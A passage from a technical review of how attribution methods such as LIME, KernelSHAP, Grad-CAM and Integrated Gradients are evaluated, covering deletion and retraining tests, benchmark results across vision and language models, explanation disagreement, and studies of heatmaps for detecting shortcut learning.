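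The running example shows how the two can disagree if we add a third feature, x3, that the network ignores. Either x1 or x2 is still enough for the full score of 1. The table lists the scores after zero, one, two and three steps, and the area under the straight lines joining them, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1.

| Ranking | Scores in deletion | Area | Scores in insertion | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
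| x1, x2, x3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

The ranking x1, x3, x2 wrongly puts the useless feature, x3, above x2. Insertion cannot detect this mistake, because x1 alone produces the full score. Deletion detects it, but scores this ranking the same as the one that puts x3 first. Distinguishing all three rankings requires both areas.

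Both areas depend only on the order of the attributions, not on their sizes. Faithfulness correlation, a related measure, compares the sizes with the drops in score, but Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Explainability Transfer?* that it hardly distinguished between the methods they tested.

Deletion tests also produce inputs unlike the training data. Hooker and colleagues replaced 90% of the pixels of each ImageNet photograph, chosen at random, with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained a new ResNet-50 on images altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification therefore remained, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images. A deletion curve may be steep for the same reason.

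The test can also be circular. If it removes patches one at a time by painting them grey, occlusion with the same grey patches ranks them by the drop that the test measures at its first step, so no other method can beat occlusion at that step. The circularity is greater for a learned deletion mask, because its search optimises almost the same quantity that the test measures. If the test also fills holes in the same way as the search, a good score shows that the search worked on this measure, not that the mask found what the network uses on intact images. For a similar reason, Integrated Gradients with a blurred baseline agrees with tests that blur pixels, as Sturmfels and colleagues observed. Using a fill that none of the compared methods uses reduces the advantage, and repeating the test with several fills shows how much the ranking of methods depends on the fill.

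Some tests for language models keep each token at random, with a probability equal to its attribution, instead of deleting tokens outright. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a bias in this procedure. Suppose one method gives three words attributions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.45, 0.3 and 0.15. The rankings and proportions are the same, but the test keeps an average of 1.8 words for the first method and 0.9 for the second, so the first is likely to preserve the prediction better.

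Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's attributions to a power that makes their average equal a chosen target. For a target of 0.6, the second method's values become about 0.72, 0.61 and 0.46, and the test keeps 1.8 words on average for both methods. Varying the target shows whether a few words are enough for the prediction or whether the evidence is spread across the text. The altered inputs are still unlike the training data, because the test replaces each hidden word with a vector of zeros.

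They run the test both with attention weights that adapt to the altered text and with weights fixed at their original values. Fixing the weights leaves out a word's influence on where the model attends. The fixed version probably favors methods such as CP-LRP, which also treat attention weights as constants, so the test can be circular here too.

### Retraining after the deletion

Hooker and colleagues made retraining part of the test, which they call ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). They compute an attribution for every training and test image and replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy. The lower the accuracy, the better the method identified informative pixels. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of photographs, with five training runs per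 setting.

Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided back-propagation did no better than an edge detector or a random ranking, and usually did worse than the random ranking. SmoothGrad did not beat the random ranking either. VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the slopes before averaging them did far better than all of these. Squaring alone, without noisy copies of the input, put the three basic methods slightly above random. The signs therefore probably caused part of their failure, since a ranking by signed value puts strong evidence against a class at the bottom.

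Smoothness may explain more of the difference. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on small photographs and found no loss of accuracy for DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and guided back-propagation until 70% of the pixels were removed. Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, which produce smooth maps, did much better, and another method did as well as they did once its maps were smoothed. A new network can recover the content of scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, which is harder when one large hole removes a whole part of the object.

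Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, measured this effect with masks that contain no information about any network. On bird photographs, removing half of the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing a random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. They then blurred the maps from various methods without using the network or the image, so the blurring could not add information about the network. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the result under ROAD, a variant that changes how pixels are removed, in 78 of 81. A better ROAR result is therefore weak evidence that a map reflects the network better, unless the maps being compared are equally smooth.

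They also prove that a map can score better on ROAR by losing all information about the model. Suppose an input consists of two independent coin flips, x1 and x2, and the label equals x1. Some models rely on x1 and others on x2, and a faithful map highlights whichever feature the model uses. Removing the highlighted feature then destroys the label information only for models that use x1. If a map always highlights x1, removing that feature always destroys the label information, so the map scores better even though it is the same for every model.

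This supports a wider objection, which *GANMEX* (2020) also raises, that ROAR measures which features are informative in the data more than which features a particular network uses. If two features carry the same information and the network uses only one, a faithful method will highlight that one. A retrained network can switch to the other and lose no accuracy, so the method gets no credit for identifying the feature the original network used. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide an effect and propose measuring at several levels of removal, since accuracy should fall sharply once all the redundant features are gone. But a faithful method need not rank the unused feature highly, so the fall may appear only after many other features have been removed.

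Hooker et al.'s demonstration of ROAR on artificial data has the same difficulty. All 16 features contain a shared noise signal, and four of them also carry information about the label. Hooker et al. treat a ranking that puts the other 12 first as the worst possible. Without retraining, removing these 12 quickly reduces a linear model's accuracy, while with retraining the accuracy holds until the informative four begin to disappear. They take this as evidence that retraining evaluates the ranking correctly. But a linear model fitted to such data generally gives the 12 features nonzero weights, because they help cancel the shared noise. These features are suppressor variables, which the original model does use.

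Zheng and colleagues designed F-Fidelity (2025) to avoid another weakness of ROAR. If ROAR removes a bird-shaped patch, the retrained network can learn the class from the shape of the hole. F-Fidelity fine-tunes the network once on inputs with randomly hidden parts, then tests every method on the same fine-tuned network. This takes much less computation than training new networks for every method. During the test, F-Fidelity hides only a random sample of the highly ranked features, so that the altered inputs resemble those used in fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network may still rely on different evidence from the original, although the difference should be smaller than after training from scratch.

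### Planting the answer

Researchers can also test a method on a case where they know the answer. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* describes a "white box check", which applies an explanation method to a transparent model as if it were a black box and compares the result with the model's known reasoning. One such case was the linear model on which LIME, at a particular kernel width, missed one of two columns with equally large coefficients. Failing such a test is strong evidence against a method's settings, but passing does not show that the method works on deep networks, because most methods agree on linear models.

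For a neural network, researchers can instead control the data, as with the simulated DNA sequences with inserted motifs and the paired photographs of Yona and Greenfeld. CLEVR-XAI uses questions about rendered scenes of simple objects, and the program that generates each scene also records which objects the answer depends on. FunnyBirds uses rendered birds assembled from parts such as beaks, wings and feet. Researchers can render the same bird without its beak, so removing a part leaves no grey hole. They then compare the drop in score with the importance that a method assigned to the part.

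Controlling the data does not fully determine what the network uses. A network that names a shape with 99% accuracy must be using the shape, but the network for the paired photographs reached only about 77%, so it could be relying more on other cues. The review therefore recommends checking the model's accuracy before treating the intended reasoning as the correct answer. FunnyBirds avoids part of this problem by measuring the network's response directly. However, it removes one part at a time, as single-feature occlusion does, though with better images. If a beak and a wing are each enough to identify the species, the reference answer for both is therefore 0.

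Nishankar and colleagues note that correct answers are rare outside such synthetic settings. Their benchmark of August 2026 uses real photographs and measures localisation with the pointing game. A method scores a hit if its highest-ranked pixel lies on the labelled object, and the result is the share of hits. When the object's box covers 60% of the image, a random pixel hits it 60% of the time. A stricter version measures what share of the whole heatmap lies within an exact outline of the object. Grad-CAM and its relatives did best on most networks when scored with boxes, but scoring with exact outlines showed that this was mostly because the boxes were easy to hit.

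Both versions of the pointing game score a map on whether it finds the object, even if the network didn't use the object. If a network recognises a boat by the water around it, a faithful explanation highlights the water and counts as a miss.

### Giving LIME and SHAP the same tests

All of these tests work on LIME and KernelSHAP, because they need only the attributions and some control over the network or the data. The conditions are not always equal, though. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) randomised a network's last layer and found a rank correlation of 0.11 between the old and new attributions for SHAP, compared with 0.49 for single-feature occlusion. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) also ran a randomisation test on a model-agnostic, mask-based method.

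A low correlation between LIME explanations of the original and randomised networks may partly reflect LIME's random sampling. In the experiment on scanned documents, two LIME runs on the same network often ranked quickshift superpixels differently. A fair randomisation test therefore has to include repeated runs on the original network and count only the change beyond the variation between those runs. Superpixels can also make the explanations look more similar, because their boundaries come from the image and stay the same when the weights change.

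In deletion and insertion tests, the methods being compared should rank the same set of regions. If the test removes whole superpixels for LIME but scattered pixels for a gradient method, the holes differ in shape as well as position. Summing the gradient method's attributions within each superpixel solves this, provided the test also fills the holes in a way that favours neither method.

The main obstacle to using ROAR is the amount of computation it requires. ImageNet has 1,281,167 training images, so LIME with 1,000 queries per image would need about 1.3 billion runs of the network before retraining could begin. A gradient needs one forward and one backward pass per image. Comparing methods with ROAR is practical for small datasets, and for DeepSHAP, which uses back-propagation.

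Planted answers avoid most of these problems, but the answer has to be the quantity the method is meant to estimate. A benchmark that accepts only a linear model's weights would mark KernelSHAP as wrong because it returns contributions instead of slopes.

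## Measured comparisons with LIME and SHAP: accuracy, stability and running time

Only two of the six earlier attribution benchmarks that Nishankar and colleagues list include methods that hide parts of the input. Two studies from 2026 fill part of this gap for images, and two more cover text. LIME and KernelSHAP are slower than almost all the other methods and better than the plain gradient on several measures, but their rank depends heavily on the network and on how a test treats superpixels.

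### Passes through the network

The table gives how many forward and backward passes each method uses for one explanation at common settings. The KernelSHAP figure is for an image with 80 superpixels.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input, Grad-CAM, LRP | 1 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 noisy copies | 50 | 50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 | 20 to 300 |
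| Occlusion, window of 64 pixels moved by 8 | 442 | 0 |
| LIME, default for images | 1,000 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | About 2,200 | 0 |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | 0 |

These counts do not translate directly into seconds, because a forward pass alone takes less time than a forward and a backward pass together, and a graphics processor can handle many altered copies of an image at once. On ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, *Playing the Network Backward* reports 0.02 seconds for a gradient, 0.10 for AttnLRP, 1.12 for SmoothGrad with 50 copies and 6.71 for KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP took roughly 300 times as long as the gradient, although it ran about 2,200 times as many forward passes.

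Nishankar and colleagues timed 13 methods on eight image networks. Gradient times input took an average of 22 milliseconds per image, Grad-CAM 27, Integrated Gradients 480, RISE 670, LIME about 1,500 and occlusion about 11,000. They did not time KernelSHAP.

The small differences in these timings mean little. SmoothGrad was fastest at 21 milliseconds, compared with 32 for the plain gradient, but it averages several gradients and so cannot take less computation than one. Fixed overheads probably make up most of the running time of the fastest methods. The order of the slow methods depends on their settings. RISE took a sixteenth of the time that occlusion did, although it normally needs more passes. Moving the occlusion window twice as far at each step would cut occlusion's passes to about a quarter.

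### Eight networks and 1,000 photographs

The benchmark used the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs for every network, and each explanation was for the class the network predicted. The networks were ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and six newer designs. The newer designs include Swin-B, which restricts attention to small windows of the image, and two EfficientViT networks, which use linear attention, a form that omits the softmax and needs less computation.

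The table shows how often the highest-ranked pixel fell inside a box around the object. A random pixel falls inside the box about 60% of the time. The last column gives each method's worst result across the eight networks.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 | Worst of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
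| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Nishankar and colleagues conclude that computationally intensive perturbation methods bring little practical gain over Grad-CAM. The averages support this, since Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and LIME all average about 0.87. But LIME never fell below 0.80, while every other method they ran on all eight networks scored 0.70 or lower on at least one. Someone who has to explain an unfamiliar type of network may value that consistency more than a high average. One would hope for it from a model-agnostic method, which makes no assumption about the layers.

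The results changed when the benchmark scored four gradient methods, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ against exact outlines of the objects. No method placed more than 60% of its attribution on the object, compared with 18% for a random map. Grad-CAM's perfect score on Swin-B fell to 0.51, and VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. The benchmark did not score LIME, RISE, occlusion or Integrated Gradients against these outlines.

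### Rankings change with the architecture

Nishankar and colleagues tested whether methods that do well on one network also do well on another. They ranked the methods by their box results on each network and correlated the rankings. The average correlation was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and unrelated rankings give about 0. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

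Part of this weak agreement may be noise. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 applicable methods scored between 0.92 and 0.98, and with 1,000 images a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 can easily arise by chance. A method can therefore move several places in the ranking without becoming noticeably better or worse. The failures of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are too large to explain by chance. The networks also differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so not every difference between them can be attributed to architecture.

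Grad-CAM failed on the two EfficientViT networks, which use linear attention. Its box result was 0.70 on the smaller network and 0.55 on the larger one, where only 27% of its attribution lay on the object. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention mixes information from the whole image into every position. In a check on 20 images, the strength of the final features varied about half as much from place to place as in Swin-B. Grad-CAM still produces a clear peak from such features, but often in the wrong place. A missing feature map is not the cause, because both networks have a final grid of 7 by 7 positions, as Swin-B does. SmoothGrad, which follows the gradient all the way to the pixels, scored 0.92 on both networks.

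Grad-CAM++ failed on ViT-B/16, where plain Grad-CAM worked well. The proposed reason is that Grad-CAM++ computes its weights with a fraction whose denominator can come close to zero. In simplified form, the fraction is 1 / (2 + s · ΣA), where s is the slope and ΣA is the sum of the activations. The denominator is at least 2 if neither is negative, but a transformer's activations can be negative. With a slope of 1, a sum of −1.9 gives a weight of 10 and a sum of −1.99 gives a weight of 100, so a tiny change in the image can change the map completely.

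Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens mainly when attention connects all positions, because the denominator then combines many terms of different signs. They reran Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 100 images and measured how much small amounts of noise changed the maps. The two methods were equally stable on Swin-B, which limits attention to small windows. On ViT-B/16, the median change was 0.24 times the size of the map for Grad-CAM and 2.03 times for Grad-CAM++, and the largest change for Grad-CAM++ was 523 times. On MaxViT-S, another network with global attention, Grad-CAM++ gave no usable map for 78 of the 100 images. These results fit the explanation but are not direct measurements of the denominators.

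The rerun also revealed a problem with the main results. The average change for plain Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the full benchmark but 0.27 with a second implementation. Software and the exact choice of layer can affect the results as much as the choice of method.

### Stability under small changes

The benchmark measured stability for all 13 methods by adding slight noise to each image three times and recording the largest relative change in the map. A value of 1 means the change was as large as the original map.

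| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Range over all networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 0.77 to 2.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.86 to 1.75 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.24 to 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.18 to 1.94 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.19 to 0.44 |
| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 | 1.27 to 3.18 |

RISE ranked best overall in this test, and LIME was among the methods that did significantly worse. But RISE maps were almost flat, with nearly the same value at every pixel, so there was little in them that could change. Attention rollout was even more stable on ViT-B/16, at 0.09, but its maps were also nearly flat and located objects poorly.

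LIME's stability ranking depends on the test. *Playing the Network Backward* used 50 noisy copies of each image and found LIME more stable than the gradient on ResNet-50 (0.92 against 1.45), whereas the benchmark found the opposite. Both studies found SmoothGrad more stable than LIME on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. KernelSHAP, which only *Playing the Network Backward* tested, was close to LIME on all three of that study's networks, with values between 0.90 and 0.99.

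### LIME and KernelSHAP against LRP

*Playing the Network Backward* also compares the accuracy of LIME and KernelSHAP with that of backward methods on 565 ImageNet photographs with exact outlines. Both surrogate methods used about 80 SLIC superpixels.

The table shows four measures on each network. "Any pixel" is the share of images in which at least one of the highest-ranked pixels lay on the object. "One pixel" is the expected share of images in which one of these pixels, drawn at random, lay on the object. The last two columns give the area under the curve of the class logit as the test removes the highest-ranked pixels or square patches. Lower is better, and these areas can be compared only within a network.

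| Network and method | Any pixel | One pixel | Removing pixels | Removing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16: KernelSHAP | 0.96 | 0.83 | 7.50 | 5.14 |
| ViT-B/16: LIME | 0.90 | 0.69 | 7.68 | 5.38 |
| ViT-B/16: LRP, gamma rule | 0.87 | 0.87 | 6.64 | 4.45 |
| ViT-B/16: gradient | 0.36 | 0.36 | 8.08 | 6.03 |
| VGG-16: KernelSHAP | 0.95 | 0.83 | 12.82 | 6.14 |
| VGG-16: LIME | 0.97 | 0.83 | 12.62 | 5.79 |
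| VGG-16: LRP, gamma rule | 0.69 | 0.69 | 10.07 | 5.01 |
| VGG-16: gradient | 0.74 | 0.74 | 10.96 | 6.47 |
| ResNet-50: KernelSHAP | 0.97 | 0.83 | 5.81 | 4.73 |
| ResNet-50: LIME | 0.93 | 0.73 | 5.99 | 4.76 |
| ResNet-50: LRP, gamma rule | 0.84 | 0.84 | 4.53 | 3.94 |
| ResNet-50: gradient | 0.56 | 0.56 | 5.91 | 5.03 |

Under the pointing game's usual rule (the "any pixel" column), KernelSHAP and LIME lead on all three networks. Much of this lead comes from their superpixels. Every pixel in a superpixel has the same attribution, so the highest value typically covers more than 1,000 pixels, and the rule counts a hit if any of them falls on the object. A gradient or LRP map usually has only one highest pixel. When the test instead draws one of the highest pixels at random, KernelSHAP's score on ViT-B/16 falls from 0.96 to 0.83, below LRP's. The same software scored the benchmark with eight networks,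 so this rule may also contribute to LIME's steady results there.

Superpixels have the opposite effect when the test removes pixels. Each step removes about 520 pixels, slightly less than an average superpixel. With LRP, these can be the most damaging pixels from anywhere in the image, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP cannot rank pixels within a superpixel. Scattered holes may also disturb a network more than one compact hole of the same total area. On VGG-16, even the plain gradient did better than LIME and KernelSHAP in this test.

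Removing square patches of 39 by 39 pixels makes the comparison fairer, because the test first adds up the attributions within each patch. LIME and KernelSHAP then beat both the gradient and Integrated Gradients, whose areas were 5.71, 6.44 and 4.95, on all three networks. They still trailed LRP on all three, so LRP's advantage does not come only from its finer resolution.

The comparison also favours LRP because the researchers chose its settings from 15 to 30 combinations on a separate set of 50 photographs, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP each had one fixed setting. But KernelSHAP filled hidden superpixels with the image's average, as the removal tests did, which should have helped it. On ViT-B/16, the results for a second set of photographs, from Pascal VOC, divided the methods the same way. KernelSHAP and LIME led the pointing game, and AttnLRP and the gamma rule lowered the logit most when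 the test removed pixels.

The larger benchmark has no figures for LIME, but there are some for the share of attribution that falls on the object. LIME placed 54% of its attribution on the object for ViT-B/16, 60% for VGG-16 and 55% for ResNet-50, while KernelSHAP placed about 56% there for each network. The gradient's shares were lower, at 41%, 52% and 48% respectively. Grad-CAM reached 66% for ResNet-50 but only 56% for VGG-16, so LIME was well behind it on ResNet-50 and ahead of it on VGG-16.

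When tuned for localisation, the Routing Game from *Playing the Network Backward* placed 71% of its attribution on the object on ViT-B/16, more than any existing method tested. However, it did worse than AttnLRP in a pixel-removal test, scoring 7.48 against 6.43, where lower is better. Sharper maps can leave out surroundings that the network uses.

Superpixels affect the randomisation test too. After most of the weights of VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 were randomised, the edges in LIME's and KernelSHAP's maps still correlated at about 0.86 with those in the original maps, but the pixel rankings correlated at only 0.08 to 0.26. For Integrated Gradients, the edges correlated at about 0.35 and the rankings at 0.21 and 0.27. LIME and KernelSHAP would therefore score much worse on a measure based on the maps' appearance than on one based on ranks.

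### Running time on language models

Hiding one part at a time takes a lot of computation on a long text, because every token needs another pass through a large model. Huang and Chan timed explanations of film reviews on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Two of the methods they timed alter the input in a way comparable to LIME and SHAP, which they did not include. Value zeroing sets the representation of one token at a time to zero, and ReAGent replaces tokens with alternatives from a second language model.

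| Method | Seconds per review |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.31 |
| Gradient, gradient times input | 0.63 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients, 16 points | 6.45 |
| ReAGent | 17.5 |
| Value zeroing | 45.2 |

Integrated Gradients used fewer points here than the 20 to 300 its inventors found necessary. At the same speed per point, 100 points would take about 40 seconds, nearly as long as value zeroing. A gradient method can therefore lose its speed advantage over hiding tokens if it needs many gradients.

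The slower methods did not give clearly better explanations. Huang and Chan measured how well the model's output was preserved when only the important words remained, keeping the same expected number of words for each method. On Llama, averaged over five datasets, Integrated Gradients scored 0.504, the gradient 0.500, value zeroing 0.495 and random attributions 0.427. When they removed the important words instead, value zeroing scored 0.766, slightly below the 0.779 for random attributions, and the gradient scored 0.878. On Mistral 7B, value zeroing did better than the gradient in the removal test, so its weak result on Llama does not hold for every model.

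### Surrogates and gradients in document search

Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, compared gradient methods directly with LIME and KernelSHAP on text. They studied systems in which a retriever finds documents relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. The retriever turns the question and each document into vectors and multiplies them to get a similarity score, which the researchers used the methods to explain.

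To test the explanations, the researchers masked a document's words from most to least important, then in the opposite order, and measured the gap between the two effects on the score. A random ranking gives a gap of 0. The table shows results for two retrievers. It includes Integrated Gradients with two baselines, the token for unknown words and the token that pads short texts to a fixed length.

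| Method | DRAGON | Arctic Embed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.21 | −0.18 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients, unknown-word baseline | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Randl and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients is the most faithful method overall, but its lead is small and depends on the baseline token. With the padding token, it would have ranked below LIME and KernelSHAP on both retrievers. Randl and colleagues chose the unknown-word token because it did best on the same measure, while LIME and KernelSHAP had no comparable setting to tune. Plain gradients were much less faithful, and on Arctic Embed 2 their ranking was worse than a random one.

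LIME and KernelSHAP used ten queries per feature, with neighbouring tokens grouped so that no document had more than 63 features. They therefore needed up to 630 forward passes per document, compared with 100 gradients for Integrated Gradients. Grouping limits the computation for a long document but also makes the explanation coarser.

For the language model that writes the answer, Randl and colleagues treated each retrieved document as one feature. Five documents have only 32 combinations, so they could compute exact Shapley values and check the approximations against them. They improved KernelSHAP by averaging many fits, each to a different subset of the same queries. With 20 queries, the average of 200 fits was significantly closer to the exact values than a single fit, and the extra fits did not require running the language model again.

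Estimating Shapley values more accurately did not make the explanations noticeably more faithful. LIME, ordinary KernelSHAP and the averaged versions did about equally well when the test removed documents. Explaining each word of the answer separately mattered more. ContextCite and MIRAGE, which give each document a single number for the whole answer, scored about half as high or lower. A single number cannot show, for example, that a document supplied only a date.

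### Models without gradients

All these comparisons assume that the user can run every method, but the backward methods cannot be used on closed models. Huang and Chan acknowledge this limit for their own gradient method, which took only 0.32 seconds per review on Llama.

LIME and KernelSHAP can still be used, though they may need more than the text of an answer. To compare different sets of documents, Randl and colleagues fed the original answer back to the language model word by word and recorded the probability of each next word. An interface that returns only finished text does not provide these probabilities, so the user has to compare newly generated answers instead, which takes further queries.

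### When explanations disagree

Two methods can explain the same prediction differently, and average results over many inputs do not help a user decide what to do when this happens. Krishna and colleagues (2022) named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They asked data scientists what counts as disagreement and used the answers to define measures, such as whether two explanations share the same top features, rank them in the same order and give them the same signs.

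The measures can give very different results for the same pair of explanations. Suppose one method's top three features for a refused loan are debts, income and age, in that order, and another's are income, debts and savings. The lists share two of three features, so their feature agreement is 2/3, but no feature has the same rank in both, so their rank agreement is 0. An analyst checking for forbidden features may only need the lists to overlap, but an applicant who is given a single reason would get a different one from each method.

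Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed. Practitioners often resolved the disagreements with rules of thumb, such as choosing the explanation that matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations and can hide the fault the user is looking for, because a model that relies on an unexpected feature will have an unexpected explanation.

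Han and colleagues later showed that two explanations can conflict because they describe different neighbourhoods of the input, so some disagreement should remain. Random sampling adds to this. In the credit experiment, even two KernelSHAP runs on the same applicant often disagreed, so a difference between one LIME explanation and one KernelSHAP explanation is weak evidence that the methods differ. Repeating each method several times shows how much of the disagreement is noise.

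Faithfulness tests cannot always settle the remaining differences between explanations. When either of two features is enough for the full score, as in the running example, deletion and insertion tests give the same result whichever feature an explanation ranks first.

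## Finding a model's faults, and models built to hide them

People often use attributions to look for faults in a model, such as reliance on something in the training data that is irrelevant to the task. One practical test of an explanation method is therefore whether it helps someone find a real fault. The test is harder when the developer wants to hide the fault.

### The horse classifier and the copyright notice

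Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but actually relied on the questioners' facial expressions. It could not answer when it could not see a face. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that machine-learning researchers use the horse's name for models that rely on a shortcut, which is an unintended cue in the training data.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used LRP to find a shortcut in a classifier of photographs from Pascal VOC 2007. The classifier was a Fisher vector model rather than a neural network. It describes an image by statistics of many small patches and passes them to a linear classifier. Its average precision on horses, which measures how well it ranks photographs with horses above the rest, was 80.5%, compared with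 81.6% for a neural network.

The LRP heatmap for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, while the one for the Fisher vector model highlighted a copyright notice in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried such notices, and nobody had spotted them when putting the dataset together. The test photographs carried them too, so nobody could have detected the problem from the model's score.

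Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the photographs. When they removed the notice, the model no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the notice onto a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse. These edits are stronger evidence that the model relied on the notice than the heatmap, which was only a guide to where to look.

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow and unreliable. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes heatmaps for all images of a class and groups similar ones, so a person only has to look at the groups. For the horse photographs, it found four groups. The heatmaps in one group highlighted horses with riders, those in another highlighted hurdles and similar surroundings, and those in the other two highlighted the notice, one group for upright photographs and one for wide ones.

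SpRAy also found that the neural network had learned to use padding as a shortcut for recognising aeroplanes. The researchers had padded the edges of photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. They had missed the shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested 15 attribution methods on a network trained with a deliberate shortcut. They pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained the network to tell birds from dogs. It classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the shortcut.

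The structural similarity between each method's heatmap and a mask covering only the background was 0.70 for Integrated Gradients, 0.65 for LRP's epsilon rule, 0.62 for the gradient, 0.59 for LIME and 0.58 for KernelSHAP. LIME and KernelSHAP therefore had no advantage here. VarGrad scored only 0.08, probably because its sparse maps never fill the background. When the mask was weighted by each method's own map of the empty background, VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98.

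In a study from the same paper, 54 people acted as testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With the gradient and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that used the background as a shortcut. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants said the heatmap had not highlighted what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway.

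Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The heatmaps could hardly have helped them, because in the experiment with birds and dogs, the map for a mislabelled training image closely resembled the map from a network trained with the correct label, with similarities between 0.73 and 0.99 for all 15 methods. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely more on heatmaps when the subject is less familiar to them than dogs.

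Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of pre-pubertal children and trained a network to estimate the stage of development. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time. The table gives the structural similarity between heatmaps, where 1 means identical.

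| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided back-propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Network that ignores the tag, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two networks, on X-rays without a tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also partly highlighted it when the network ignored it. On photographs of dogs, the gradient map matched a map of the tag alone more closely for the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test for a shortcut by editing the image, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

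The last row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at X-rays without one. Guided back-propagation produces much the same map for both networks. The other maps differ more, but the user has no sound network for comparison, and the maps cannot highlight a tag that is absent from the X-ray. When the shortcut was a blurred background instead of a tag, all four methods performed poorly even if the user knew about it.

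In a second user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale. Half of the groups learned in advance which shortcuts were possible. The table gives the median ratings for a classifier that relied on a shortcut. TCAV measures how much a user-chosen concept, such as stripes, affects a class.

| Explanation | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
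| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

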